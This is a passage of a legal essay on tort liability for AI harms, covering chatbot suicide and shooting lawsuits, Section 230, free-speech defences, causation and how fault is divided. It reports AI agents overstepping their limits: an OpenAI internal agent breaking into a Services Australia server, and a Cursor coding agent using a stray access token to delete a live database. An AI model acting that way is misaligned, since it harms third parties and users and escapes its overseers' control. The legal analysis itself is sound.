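The Third Restatement has a shorter test that requires the plaintiff to show two things. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. A developer can therefore defeat the claim just by showing that the activity is in common usage.

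Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models is clearly not in common usage, because few companies have the computing power it takes. One could object that more than a billion people use AI, but Weil can reply that these users don't train the models, just as people who live in buildings don't blast the foundations.

That reply doesn't quite succeed. According to the Third Restatement's own commentary, an activity can be in common usage even if only one company carries it out, such as supplying electricity. Hardly anyone runs a power network, but its wires reach nearly every home. Chatbots now look more like electricity than dynamite in this respect. Weil's argument is stronger for models that a company has trained but not released, or has released only to a few customers, since the public has no connection to those.

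Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally refused to apply strict liability to people who sell dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them. Courts don't treat selling guns as abnormally dangerous, for example, because the danger lies in what buyers do. This reasoning is good when a terrorist misuses a model, but weaker when an agent does harm its user never asked for.

One could limit strict liability to dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and exclude ordinary ones, such as sending email. This would largely avoid the objection that a billion people use AI, since few of them are designing pathogens. Ramakrishnan thinks the narrower rule would still face trouble as more developers, including foreign ones, acquire the same capabilities. It would also leave most injuries to negligence law. Weil's view probably wouldn't help the Raines even if courts accepted it,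 because strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities covers only the type of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous, which for Weil is mainly catastrophe.

Weil admits that treating a software project as abnormally dangerous would be a substantial innovation, and that courts would probably not do so by applying existing law mechanically. He wants judges to extend the law because the reasons behind it apply to AI. I doubt that many trial judges will. A legislature could decide the matter itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026) would have states declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

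### When an agent harms a stranger

The Raines' loss is clear, and the dispute is over fault and cause. An OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government website presents nearly the opposite problem. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the incident using documents tabled in parliament. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, OpenAI had an internal agent researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

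OpenAI later told the agency that the model had got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. The model read parts of program files, listed others, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records. The company had noted the incident internally by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September.

Criminal law is hard to apply to this. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an agent has no legal personality and so can't have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company had them, which is very difficult when the agent did something nobody directed or foresaw. The federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia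 to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

Negligence doesn't require intent, so a civil suit looks more promising at first. If American law applied, a court might well find that OpenAI was careless. The AI researcher Toby Walsh says the company could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would also have stopped the agent doing its research, but OpenAI could probably have limited it to reading public pages.

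A negligence claim is difficult because the agent didn't injure anyone or damage any property. Services Australia lost staff time on investigating and securing the portal, and American courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely economic loss, meaning a financial loss that doesn't come from an injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. If a careless truck driver wrecks a bridge, the owner can recover the cost of repairs, but the shops that lose customers while it is closed can't recover their lost profits. Judges fear that otherwise one careless act could lead to endless claims. That fear makes little sense for the Medicare breach, which had one obvious victim with limited losses, but the rule usually applies anyway. Australian courts are somewhat more willing to make exceptions.

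Other legal grounds have similar problems. A claimant can sue for interference with personal property, but California's Supreme Court held in 2003 that unwanted electronic messages don't qualify unless they damage the computer or impair how it works. A small test file probably does neither. The US federal computer crime statute lets victims sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion, but they must show that the defendant gained access intentionally, which is the same problem Hattie faces.

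Product liability doesn't help either. It applies only when someone sells or distributes a product, and OpenAI was using this agent inside the company. Nor was the agent providing a service to Services Australia or, as far as anyone has reported, to a customer. A court would therefore have to treat the breach as a result of how OpenAI ran its own operations, which is a matter for negligence. If a customer had been using an agent that OpenAI sold, the plaintiff could have argued product liability, but that too mainly covers injuries to people and damage to property.

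The rule that makes employers liable for torts their employees commit at work wouldn't cover an AI agent, because a computer program can't commit a tort. The new duty that Ramakrishnan proposes for intrusions avoids this problem because it falls on the developer itself. To apply to the Medicare breach, the duty would have to cover agents a company uses only internally.

Even then the damages would be small. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor, and no lawyer on a contingency fee would want the case. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government is instead planning an AI safety regulator and considering a new offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by an AI model. The regulator could also penalise companies that don't promptly report cybersecurity incidents, even if the victim lost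 almost nothing.

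## Overcoming the defences and proving the case

Whichever legal ground a plaintiff chooses, the company will try to end the case before a jury hears it. Its defences come up in a rough order, starting with whether the dispute belongs in court at all.

### Arbitration and the terms of use

Most chatbot users have accepted terms that send disputes to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator replaces the judge and jury. Arbitrators usually allow less discovery and keep their decisions confidential, so one family's win does little to help the next family's case. In September 2025 a mother told a US Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had invoked terms her son supposedly accepted at 15, including a $100 cap on the company's liability.

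Plaintiffs have good replies to an arbitration defence. An arbitration clause doesn't bind strangers to the contract, such as the victims of a shooting. Most states let minors cancel contracts, which helps the families of teenagers. If an adult user has died, whether the relatives must arbitrate depends on the state. Florida's Supreme Court held in 2013 that a dead person's arbitration agreement binds the relatives too. California courts generally let relatives bring their own wrongful death claim in court, but send the survival claim, and with it any punitive damages, to the arbitrator.

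A company that litigates for months before mentioning arbitration may lose the right to it, and OpenAI has answered the Raine complaint in court. As of December 2026, no court appears to have enforced or rejected an arbitration clause in a chatbot injury case. The nearest ruling came in a competition lawsuit claiming that Microsoft had forced OpenAI to use only its cloud computing. A federal judge in California refused to send those claims to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

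OpenAI also contends that Adam Raine broke its terms, which barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred everyone from using it for self-harm. Courts rarely let a seller escape liability for an injury by pointing to its own contract. OpenAI's failure to end the conversation after its own system had flagged Adam's messages also weakens the argument, because a company can't get much credit for a rule it doesn't enforce.

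### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A person defamed on a social network can therefore sue whoever wrote the post but not the network. National Law Review expects AI companies to claim the same protection. They can argue that a chatbot assembles its replies from other people's writing, in response to what the user types.

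Plaintiffs can answer a Section 230 defence by arguing that the company's own model composes the sentences. The statute protects a service only for content from another provider, and anyone who helped create or develop the content, even in part, counts as a provider of it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection. The defence is stronger when a chatbot merely quotes a web page.

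No court seems to have decided how Section 230 applies in a chatbot injury case. The best guide is the Los Angeles litigation over social media addiction, where Section 230 should be a better defence because other users write the posts, but it has failed anyway. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reported that a California judge had again rejected the defence and sent three test cases to trial. After the first trial, Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that the statute doesn't address the companies' design choices, and noted that she had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, according to *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (The American Bazaar, 2026).

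Those plaintiffs could separate design from content because they were complaining about features such as autoplay and endless feeds. People harmed by chatbots mostly complain about what the chatbot said, so their better argument is that the words are the company's own.

### The First Amendment

If a chatbot's words are the company's own, the company can argue that the First Amendment protects them as its speech. The amendment also protects the right to hear what others say, and the law scholar Clay Calvert thinks it covers chatbot output. Calvert (2026) explains in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that this protection would defeat most tort claims, including negligence, unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's test for incitement. The test requires speech that is directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it, and hardly any chatbot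 conversation would qualify.

The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began talking to Character.AI characters modelled on *Game of Thrones*. In February 2024 he exchanged affectionate messages with one of them and shot himself moments later. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, and the defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case.

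Conway let Character.AI rely on its users' right to hear, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men whom a state had barred from buying beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared their characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway said they hadn't explained how the chatbot's output was expressive in the way video games are. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model.

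The free speech group FIRE argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that developers make expressive choices when they train and fine-tune a model. The argument has some force, since developers now publish long accounts of how they want their models to behave. But a developer that claims a model's reply as its own expression will find it harder to convince a jury that it couldn't have foreseen that reply.

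A free-speech defence may fail even if the output counts as speech. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend by phone to go through with his suicide. In 1997 a federal appeals court let murder victims' relatives sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. Courts have usually protected books and songs blamed for suicides, but those were addressed to the public. A chatbot's repeated conversations with one user about that user's own plan more closely resemble the phone calls in the Massachusetts case.

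Conway's ruling is a limited precedent because it binds no other court and decided only that the case could proceed. In July 2025, Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*), and the case settled before any later appeal. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins like this may give plaintiffs false hope.

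### Whether a chatbot is a product

Conway held that, for product liability, Character.AI's app is a product only so far as the claims arise from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Courts have long refused to treat words and ideas as products, but a Florida trial court had already treated the Lyft app as one when a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver.

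Garcia's complaints about the product were that the app didn't check users' ages, had no way to report problems and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway distinguished these from complaints about what the characters said about sex and suicide, but then reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design defects. Because some design choice lies behind every reply, this reasoning largely erases her distinction, and it is probably the weakest part of the ruling.

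Field (2026) reports that in October OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing partly that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, much less a defective one. That court is in a different district of Florida and doesn't have to follow Conway, though it must also apply Florida law.

Even if OpenAI wins on this point, the negligence claims remain. Kuhl ruled in 2023 that social media platforms aren't products, but the plaintiff in her courtroom still went on to win.

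### The user's own act

Traditionally, a suicide or a stranger's crime is a superseding cause, meaning it breaks the chain of causation between a careless act and the injury. The main exception applies when the later act is the danger that made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a hospital that leaves a suicidal patient unwatched can't use the patient's suicide as a defence.

In Florida, a defendant may owe a duty to prevent a suicide if it has custody of the person. Garcia conceded that Character.AI never had custody of her son. Judge Conway still found a duty, because Florida law requires care from anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk that they are in a position to control, and Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the dangers before they released the app. Conway left the question of whether the app caused the death for later in the case.

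The Florida State University cases raise the same problem where the harm was a crime. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, then a student, with killing two people and trying to kill others in April 2025. The family of one victim, Tiru Chabba, sued in May 2026. The family alleges that ChatGPT helped Ikner operate weapons and told him when the campus would be busiest (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual replies that were widely available online and encouraged nothing illegal.

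OpenAI has contested these suits at each stage. Curley (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* that the company argued in September 2026 that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn. In its October motion, OpenAI added that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI moved to dismiss those too. No ruling had followed by early December.

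The defence can compare ChatGPT to a bookshop, which isn't liable for what a gunman does with a campus map it sold him. The Chabba family's best answer is that a bookshop sees one purchase, while ChatGPT had access to the whole conversation. EIN Presswire's *Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the complaint as describing exchanges that together "would have led any thinking human" to expect an imminent attack, and a product that failed to connect them. The argument depends on the logs, because a judge may decide that nobody could have foreseen the shooting if the dangerous questions were scattered among thousands of ordinary ones.

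The families from Tumbler Ridge have a stronger case on this point, because OpenAI's staff flagged the shooter's account internally and the company didn't alert the police, for which Altman later apologised. California has recognised since 1976 that a therapist may have to protect someone a patient threatens. The families can argue that OpenAI had a similar duty, although a chatbot company isn't a therapist. Such a duty would give companies more reason not to look for danger, a problem Ramakrishnan raises, unless courts ask what a careful company would have discovered.

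The murder of Suzanne Adams by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, shows how one set of conversations can raise both questions. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court over his suicide, three weeks after hers sued in state court over the murder. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the later suit or put it on hold, and he refused in April 2026. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused her death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused his. The ruling did not decide any issue of free speech, products or causation, but it means OpenAI must defend the same conversations in both the state suit over the murder and the federal suit over the suicide.

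California also bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), which took effect in January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm, so it covers deployers as well as developers. Without the rule, a company might have compared its agent to an independent person whose free choice breaks the chain of causation. The rule matters most for agents that do things nobody asked for.

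AB 316 doesn't create a new claim or make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and how much of the blame belongs to others. Parties will argue over which defences the law bars, because a defendant can't claim that "the model did it by itself" but can probably claim that "no careful tester would have predicted that reply". Adam Raine died before the law took effect, so a court would have to decide whether it applies to his parents' trial. No trial date had become public by early December 2026.

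### What discovery produces

The chat logs are usually the best evidence. Adam Raine's father told CBS News that his son mentioned suicide 250 to 270 times over seven months and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,300 times. OpenAI relies on the same logs. According to Calvert, the company has answered that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis lines and people he trusted more than 100 times. Both sides' counts could be right, and a jury would have to decide whether a chatbot has done enough if it recommends a helpline and then keeps discussing suicide methods.

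Third parties often don't have the chat logs. Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI refused to give it her son's full chat history, so the estate's lawyers had to start with what he had posted online. Surviving the motion to dismiss matters even more than usual for such plaintiffs, because most of their evidence may come from discovery.

Plaintiffs can also ask for other users' conversations. In the New York copyright litigation, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised chats. A similar sample in an injury case could show whether the model gave dangerous replies rarely or regularly, and the company's own test results could show whether it knew about them.

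A document obtained from the company may still be kept from the jury. The hearsay rule generally bars out-of-court statements offered to prove that they are true. An employee's message about their own work usually counts as the company's statement and can be used against it, so the plaintiff needs to know who wrote it and what their job was. In the states' suit against Meta, which later settled, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered the company to hand over metadata linking internal documents to particular people. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* reports that she also refused to exclude the whistleblower Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer. Meta had accused him of letting Signal messages delete themselves after orders to keep them. Plaintiffs' witnesses should preserve their own messages, since another judge might exclude a witness accused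 of the same thing.

### Showing that a safer design was possible

In many states, a plaintiff who challenges a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In practice, a plaintiff needs a convincing alternative in California too, because jurors want to know what the company should have done.

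The cheapest source of evidence is the company's own behaviour elsewhere. The parents of Bowen Wan, who died in February 2026 after reducing her epilepsy medication, make a more detailed version of the Raines' comparison with copyrighted material. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule that took her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero in about 25 days. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes how their lawyers use OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behaviour. The rulebook made refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users couldn't override, but gave its guidance on regulated medical advice less authority.

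The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could make a firm rule, but weaker evidence that this one would work. Software can compare a reply with a copyrighted text fairly reliably, whereas advice on tapering a drug may be dangerous for one patient and correct for another. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, and it will argue that a ban would leave many of them worse off. A narrower rule, such as a ban on writing schedules for stopping a seizure drug without a doctor's supervision, would be easier to defend.

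Plaintiffs may also want to use a company's later fixes as evidence. OpenAI, for example, withdrew GPT-4o from its consumer app the day after Wan died. American courts usually don't let a plaintiff use a later fix to prove earlier carelessness, because that might discourage companies from fixing things, but the plaintiff can use it to answer a claim that the fix was impossible. California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's version of this rule doesn't apply to strict product liability, while the federal rule does cover product defects. So if a California court treats ChatGPT as a product, its jury might hear that OpenAI withdrew the model, while a federal jury in the same city might not.

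Software can also be tested in a way that a wrecked car can't. If the developer has kept the old model, an expert can run the same conversation hundreds of times with and without a proposed safeguard, and count how often the dangerous reply appears. The results would vary with the settings, and the two sides would dispute them, but the jury would have better evidence than the conflicting opinions of two engineers.

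### Why causation is hardest in suicide cases

A test like that can only show what the chatbot would have written. The plaintiff must also prove that the user would probably have lived if the company had taken more care, which is hard because many things contribute to a suicide. In its answer in the Raine case, OpenAI points to Adam's earlier problems. Sewell Setzer had been diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder, and the gun he used was also among the causes of his death. Causation is easier for Wan's parents to prove, because the alleged link depends on a drug level that the medical examiner could measure, although people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while taking their medication.

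Courts often ask separately whether chatbots can cause suicide at all (general causation) and whether one did so in this case (specific causation). Epidemiologists answer the first question by comparing groups. Suppose the yearly suicide rate were 15 per 100,000 among heavy chatbot users and 10 per 100,000 among similar people who don't use chatbots. The relative risk, r, would be 1.5. The share of heavy users' suicides due to chatbots is (r − 1)/r, or one third, so a family relying on these statistics alone could not show that a chatbot more likely than not caused the death. It would need a relative risk above 2.

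The figures in that example are invented, and reliable real ones will be hard to get. People may turn to chatbots because they are in distress, so heavy users would have a higher suicide rate even if chatbots were harmless. Companies hold the usage data that researchers would need, which gives plaintiffs another reason to seek it in discovery. A judge can exclude an expert whose method is unreliable, and without an expert on causation many cases would end before trial.

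The logs partly make up for this. Smokers' families never had a record of each cigarette's effect, but the Raines can point to particular replies and to what Adam did next. Such evidence is strongest when a reply changed the plan, for instance by supplying a method or talking the user out of telling a parent. It is weaker when the chatbot agreed with someone who had already decided.

A failure-to-warn claim avoids some of the difficulty because it depends on a different person's choice. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers, and Conway rejected the argument that she first had to show a habit of obeying warnings. At trial she would still have had to convince the jury that keeping him off the app would have saved him.

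### The Los Angeles verdict

No jury verdict in a chatbot injury case had been publicly reported by early December 2026. The most similar completed trial, against Meta and YouTube, ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley or K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

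Her lawyers focused on infinite scroll and autoplay, which they said kept children on the platforms longer than they intended, and the defence repeatedly objected that the evidence was straying into content. Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) quotes Meta's view that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube argued that it isn't a social media platform.

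Under California law, the jurors had to decide whether the defendant's negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. Other causes don't defeat the claim unless the same harm would have happened without the negligence. The jury answered yes to every question on negligence and failure to warn by ten votes to two, according to Good Morning America, and a California civil verdict needs only nine votes.

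On the ninth day of deliberations, the jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, 70% from Meta and 30% from YouTube. It also found that both companies had acted with malice, which allowed punitive damages. Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* reports punitive awards of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, so Meta owes $4.2 million in all and YouTube $1.8 million.

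Kaley could testify about what the platforms did to her, but in the suicide cases against OpenAI, the person who knew most is dead. On the other hand, Kaley had to blame the general pull of a feed, while the Raines have the actual words of the chatbot conversations. It isn't clear which difference will matter more to a jury.

Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July (AP, 2026). The appeal was still undecided in early December. Meta expects to win on Section 230 and First Amendment grounds, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*.

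The companies have since kept most of the follow-up cases away from juries. The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026) reports that the next plaintiff settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, then dropped the claims against Meta without a settlement. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with both plaintiffs in the following trial in October, leaving Snap as the only defendant. Settled cases aren't appealed, so Kaley's case is the most likely to produce a ruling on design claims that binds California's trial courts, including the one hearing the cases against OpenAI.

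## Dividing the bill among developers, deployers and users

The Los Angeles jury split its award between two rich companies, each running its own platform. Injuries from AI often involve a developer, a deployer and a user who uses the product in a way neither company wanted. A court has to decide what each of them owes, and someone has to bear the share of anyone who can't pay.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

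The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in the 1960s that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party is the most likely to find a precaution worth paying for.

Suppose a developer's model has a filter that blocks instructions for mixing dangerous chemicals. A farm supplier builds an advice chatbot on the model and switches off the filter so that customers can ask about pesticides. One customer falsely claims to have a fumigation licence and follows the chatbot's instructions, and the resulting gas poisons people next door.

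The supplier could check licences for $200,000 a year. The developer could spend $4 million a year on a filter that works for farms without needing to be switched off. Assume that either would prevent all such accidents, which would otherwise cause expected harm of $300,000 a year. The supplier is then the cheapest avoider. But if 100 suppliers have built similar chatbots, the expected harm is $30 million a year and the licence checks would cost $20 million, while the filter still costs $4 million, so the developer is the cheapest avoider.

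The principle tends to place liability on developers for flaws that appear in every product built on a model, and on deployers for dangers that come from a particular use. The customer could have avoided the accident for nothing by not lying, but the threat of damages does little to deter someone who has no money and doesn't expect an accident.

Making the wrong company pay matters less if the companies can bargain with each other. A developer that had to pay for the poisonings could require suppliers to check licences as a condition of using its model. The neighbours have no contract with these companies, so they depend on the law.

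Real accidents often have no single cheapest avoider. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude hit a problem with its login credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held PocketOS's live database. Anthropic could perhaps have trained the model to stop and ask, Cursor could have required a person to approve deletions, and PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach. PocketOS's precaution was probably the cheapest for this one accident, but an approval step at Cursor would protect all of Cursor's customers.

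### Dividing the fault

Courts apply comparative fault in such cases. The jury gives each party a percentage of the blame, and a claimant who was partly to blame recovers that much less. California lets a claimant who was 90% at fault collect the other 10%. In Florida, since 2023, a claimant who was more than 50% at fault in a negligence case generally gets nothing. This difference between states could decide a suicide case if the jury puts most of the blame on the person who died, although some courts refuse to count the suicide itself as fault when the defendant had a duty to prevent it.

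Jurors' percentages measure blame, not the cost of precautions, so they match Calabresi's principle only roughly. But dividing damages by fault has an economic advantage over fixed shares. Suppose the law made a developer pay for half of all harm, whether or not it was careful. A $2 million precaution that prevents $3 million of harm would save the developer only $1.5 million, so the developer wouldn't take it. Under negligence, a developer that skips the precaution while everyone else is careful is the only one at fault and pays the whole $3 million. The incentive weakens if the others are careless too, because they would share the bill.

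In August 2025, a Miami jury divided fault between Tesla and a driver who was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, when his car killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend in 2019. The driver had been reaching for his phone. The jury put 67% of the fault on him and 33% on Tesla, so Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensatory damages. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

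### When only the developer can pay

Florida applies several liability, so each defendant owes only its own share of the award. Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the whole award from any one liable defendant.

Suppose a jury awards the poisoned neighbours $60 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the supplier and 20% to the customer. The supplier and the customer have no money. Under several liability the neighbours collect only $30 million, all from the developer, while under joint and several liability they can collect the full $60 million from the developer.

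A defendant that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the others, a right lawyers call contribution. Here the developer could claim $18 million from the supplier and $12 million from the customer, but it would collect nothing from either. Joint and several liability therefore moves the $30 million loss from the neighbours to the developer.

Joint and several liability lets injured people collect all their damages from any one of the defendants at fault. The argument for it is that the injured people did nothing wrong, and that the developer chose its business customers and could have insisted that they carry insurance. The argument against it is that a company with 5% of the fault might pay for everything because it is the only one with money. Some states compromise by applying the rule only to defendants whose share of the fault is above a threshold, often 50%.

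Under a measure California voters passed in 1986, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic loss, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but each owes only its own share of non-economic loss, such as pain or the loss of a family member's company. If $12 million of the neighbours' award is economic, the developer pays all of that and half of the remaining $48 million, or $36 million in total. The rule matters most when a child dies, because most of that loss is non-economic.

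California courts make an exception for strict product liability, where companies that supplied the same defective product remain jointly liable for non-economic loss too. The developer would then have to cover the supplier's 30% as well. This gives plaintiffs another reason to argue that a chatbot is a product. The table shows the results in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Developer pays | Neighbours go without |
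|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 30 | 30 |
| California, negligence | 36 | 24 |
| California, strict product liability | 50.4 | 9.6 |
| Joint and several liability | 60 | 0 |

If the injured person is the user, the court first subtracts that person's own 20% share, reducing the award from $60 million to $48 million. Joint and several liability does not restore the $12 million.

When the user commits a crime, jurors will usually put most of the blame on the criminal, who seldom has money. The family of Tiru Chabba has sued both OpenAI and the man accused of the Florida State University shooting (Brown, 2026, *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*). Several liability would normally leave such a family with little. But Florida's Supreme Court held in 1997, in a case about a shooting in a shop's car park, that a careless company can't reduce its share by blaming the criminal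 it should have guarded against. In 2023 the legislature reversed this rule for owners and operators of property but left it in place for other defendants, who seem to include OpenAI.

California law is more favorable to defendants on this point. In a 1991 case, an appeals court let a bar pay only 20% of an attack victim's non-economic losses because the jury had put 75% of the fault on the attacker. If California law governs the suit over Suzanne Adams's murder, OpenAI can try to put most of the blame on her son.

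### Indemnities, caps and disclaimers

Companies can also shift losses among themselves by contract. Suppose the farm supplier had promised to indemnify the developer (cover its legal losses) for any claim over the pesticide chatbot. Because the supplier has no money, the promise would be worthless, and under joint and several liability the developer would still bear all $60 million.

If the supplier is rich, the indemnity changes who pays. Without it, the usual approach is to split the penniless customer's $12 million share between the two companies in proportion to their fault, so the developer would pay $37.5 million and the supplier $22.5 million. With it, the supplier pays the full $60 million. The neighbours collect the same amount either way, but the developer, which the jury blamed most, pays nothing under the indemnity. That may still work well if the supplier can prevent the harm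 at the lowest cost, or if, before signing the contract, it can make the developer improve the filter. A small business that has to accept a large developer's standard terms can do neither.

Developers sometimes give the indemnity themselves, and several already promise to cover copyright claims against their business customers. If the developer had indemnified the supplier for injuries, the neighbours might gain even under several liability. Depending on the indemnity's wording, the supplier could demand its $18 million from the developer before paying anything itself, and the neighbours could then try to collect that money. If they succeeded, their total would rise from $30 million to $48 million.

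A liability cap limits what one party to a contract can recover from the other. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service, quotes a clause in Anthropic's consumer terms that limits the company's total liability to the greater of $100 or the customer's last 12 months of fees. For someone who has paid $20 a month for a year, the cap is $240. Disclaimers also assign responsibility in advance. An earlier version of Anthropic's commercial terms made business customers responsible for judging whether the model's outputs suited their purposes.

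These terms don't bind strangers such as the neighbours, and customers can often escape them too, at least for physical injuries. The commercial code that nearly every state has adopted presumes that a clause limiting damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unfair, although a court would first have to treat the chatbot as goods. California doesn't let companies contract out of liability for deliberate harm, and its Supreme Court decided in 2025 that they can't cap damages for it either. Caps are much more reliable between businesses when the loss is financial and the harm was careless rather than deliberate. They would probably matter a great deal in a dispute like the one PocketOS could have had with Cursor.

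### Deployers that have had to answer for their AI

The best-known decision against a deployer involved a small sum. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the page it linked to ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

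In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one page against another. The airline's defence based on its contract terms also failed because it never produced them. Rivers ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

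The ruling binds no court, and Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. Its reasoning applies most easily to a business that gives its own customers wrong information, and Rivers didn't have to consider whether a supplier was also to blame. If another company had built the chatbot, Air Canada would have had to recover the money from that company separately. Moffatt had no lawyer and paid 125 dollars in fees, so the case shows a cheap way to bring claims that no contingency-fee lawyer would take.

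Two weeks later the regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result for a company that was not the defendant's customer. A business information service had used automated software to process public records and wrongly reported that the company was about to be struck off the register for lack of assets. The court held the service responsible and rejected its argument that no person had been involved. Courts have not accepted that excuse from users either. Since 2023, American judges have fined many lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot had invented.

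### Who answers for an agent

AI agents make liability harder to divide because they can do things that neither the developer nor the user chose. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' hacking by the end of September 2026.

In its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before its planned public share sale, Anthropic told investors that it doesn't know how courts will divide such losses. Customers could sue Anthropic even if they configured, deployed or supervised the agent themselves, according to the account of the filing in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. The company's terms are meant to limit its liability, but it concedes that they may not be "enforceable or adequate" after a serious incident. It also doubts that it could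 buy enough insurance, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Lawyers write these passages partly to protect a company from investor lawsuits, so the passages are better evidence of what the law leaves open than of what Anthropic expects to pay.

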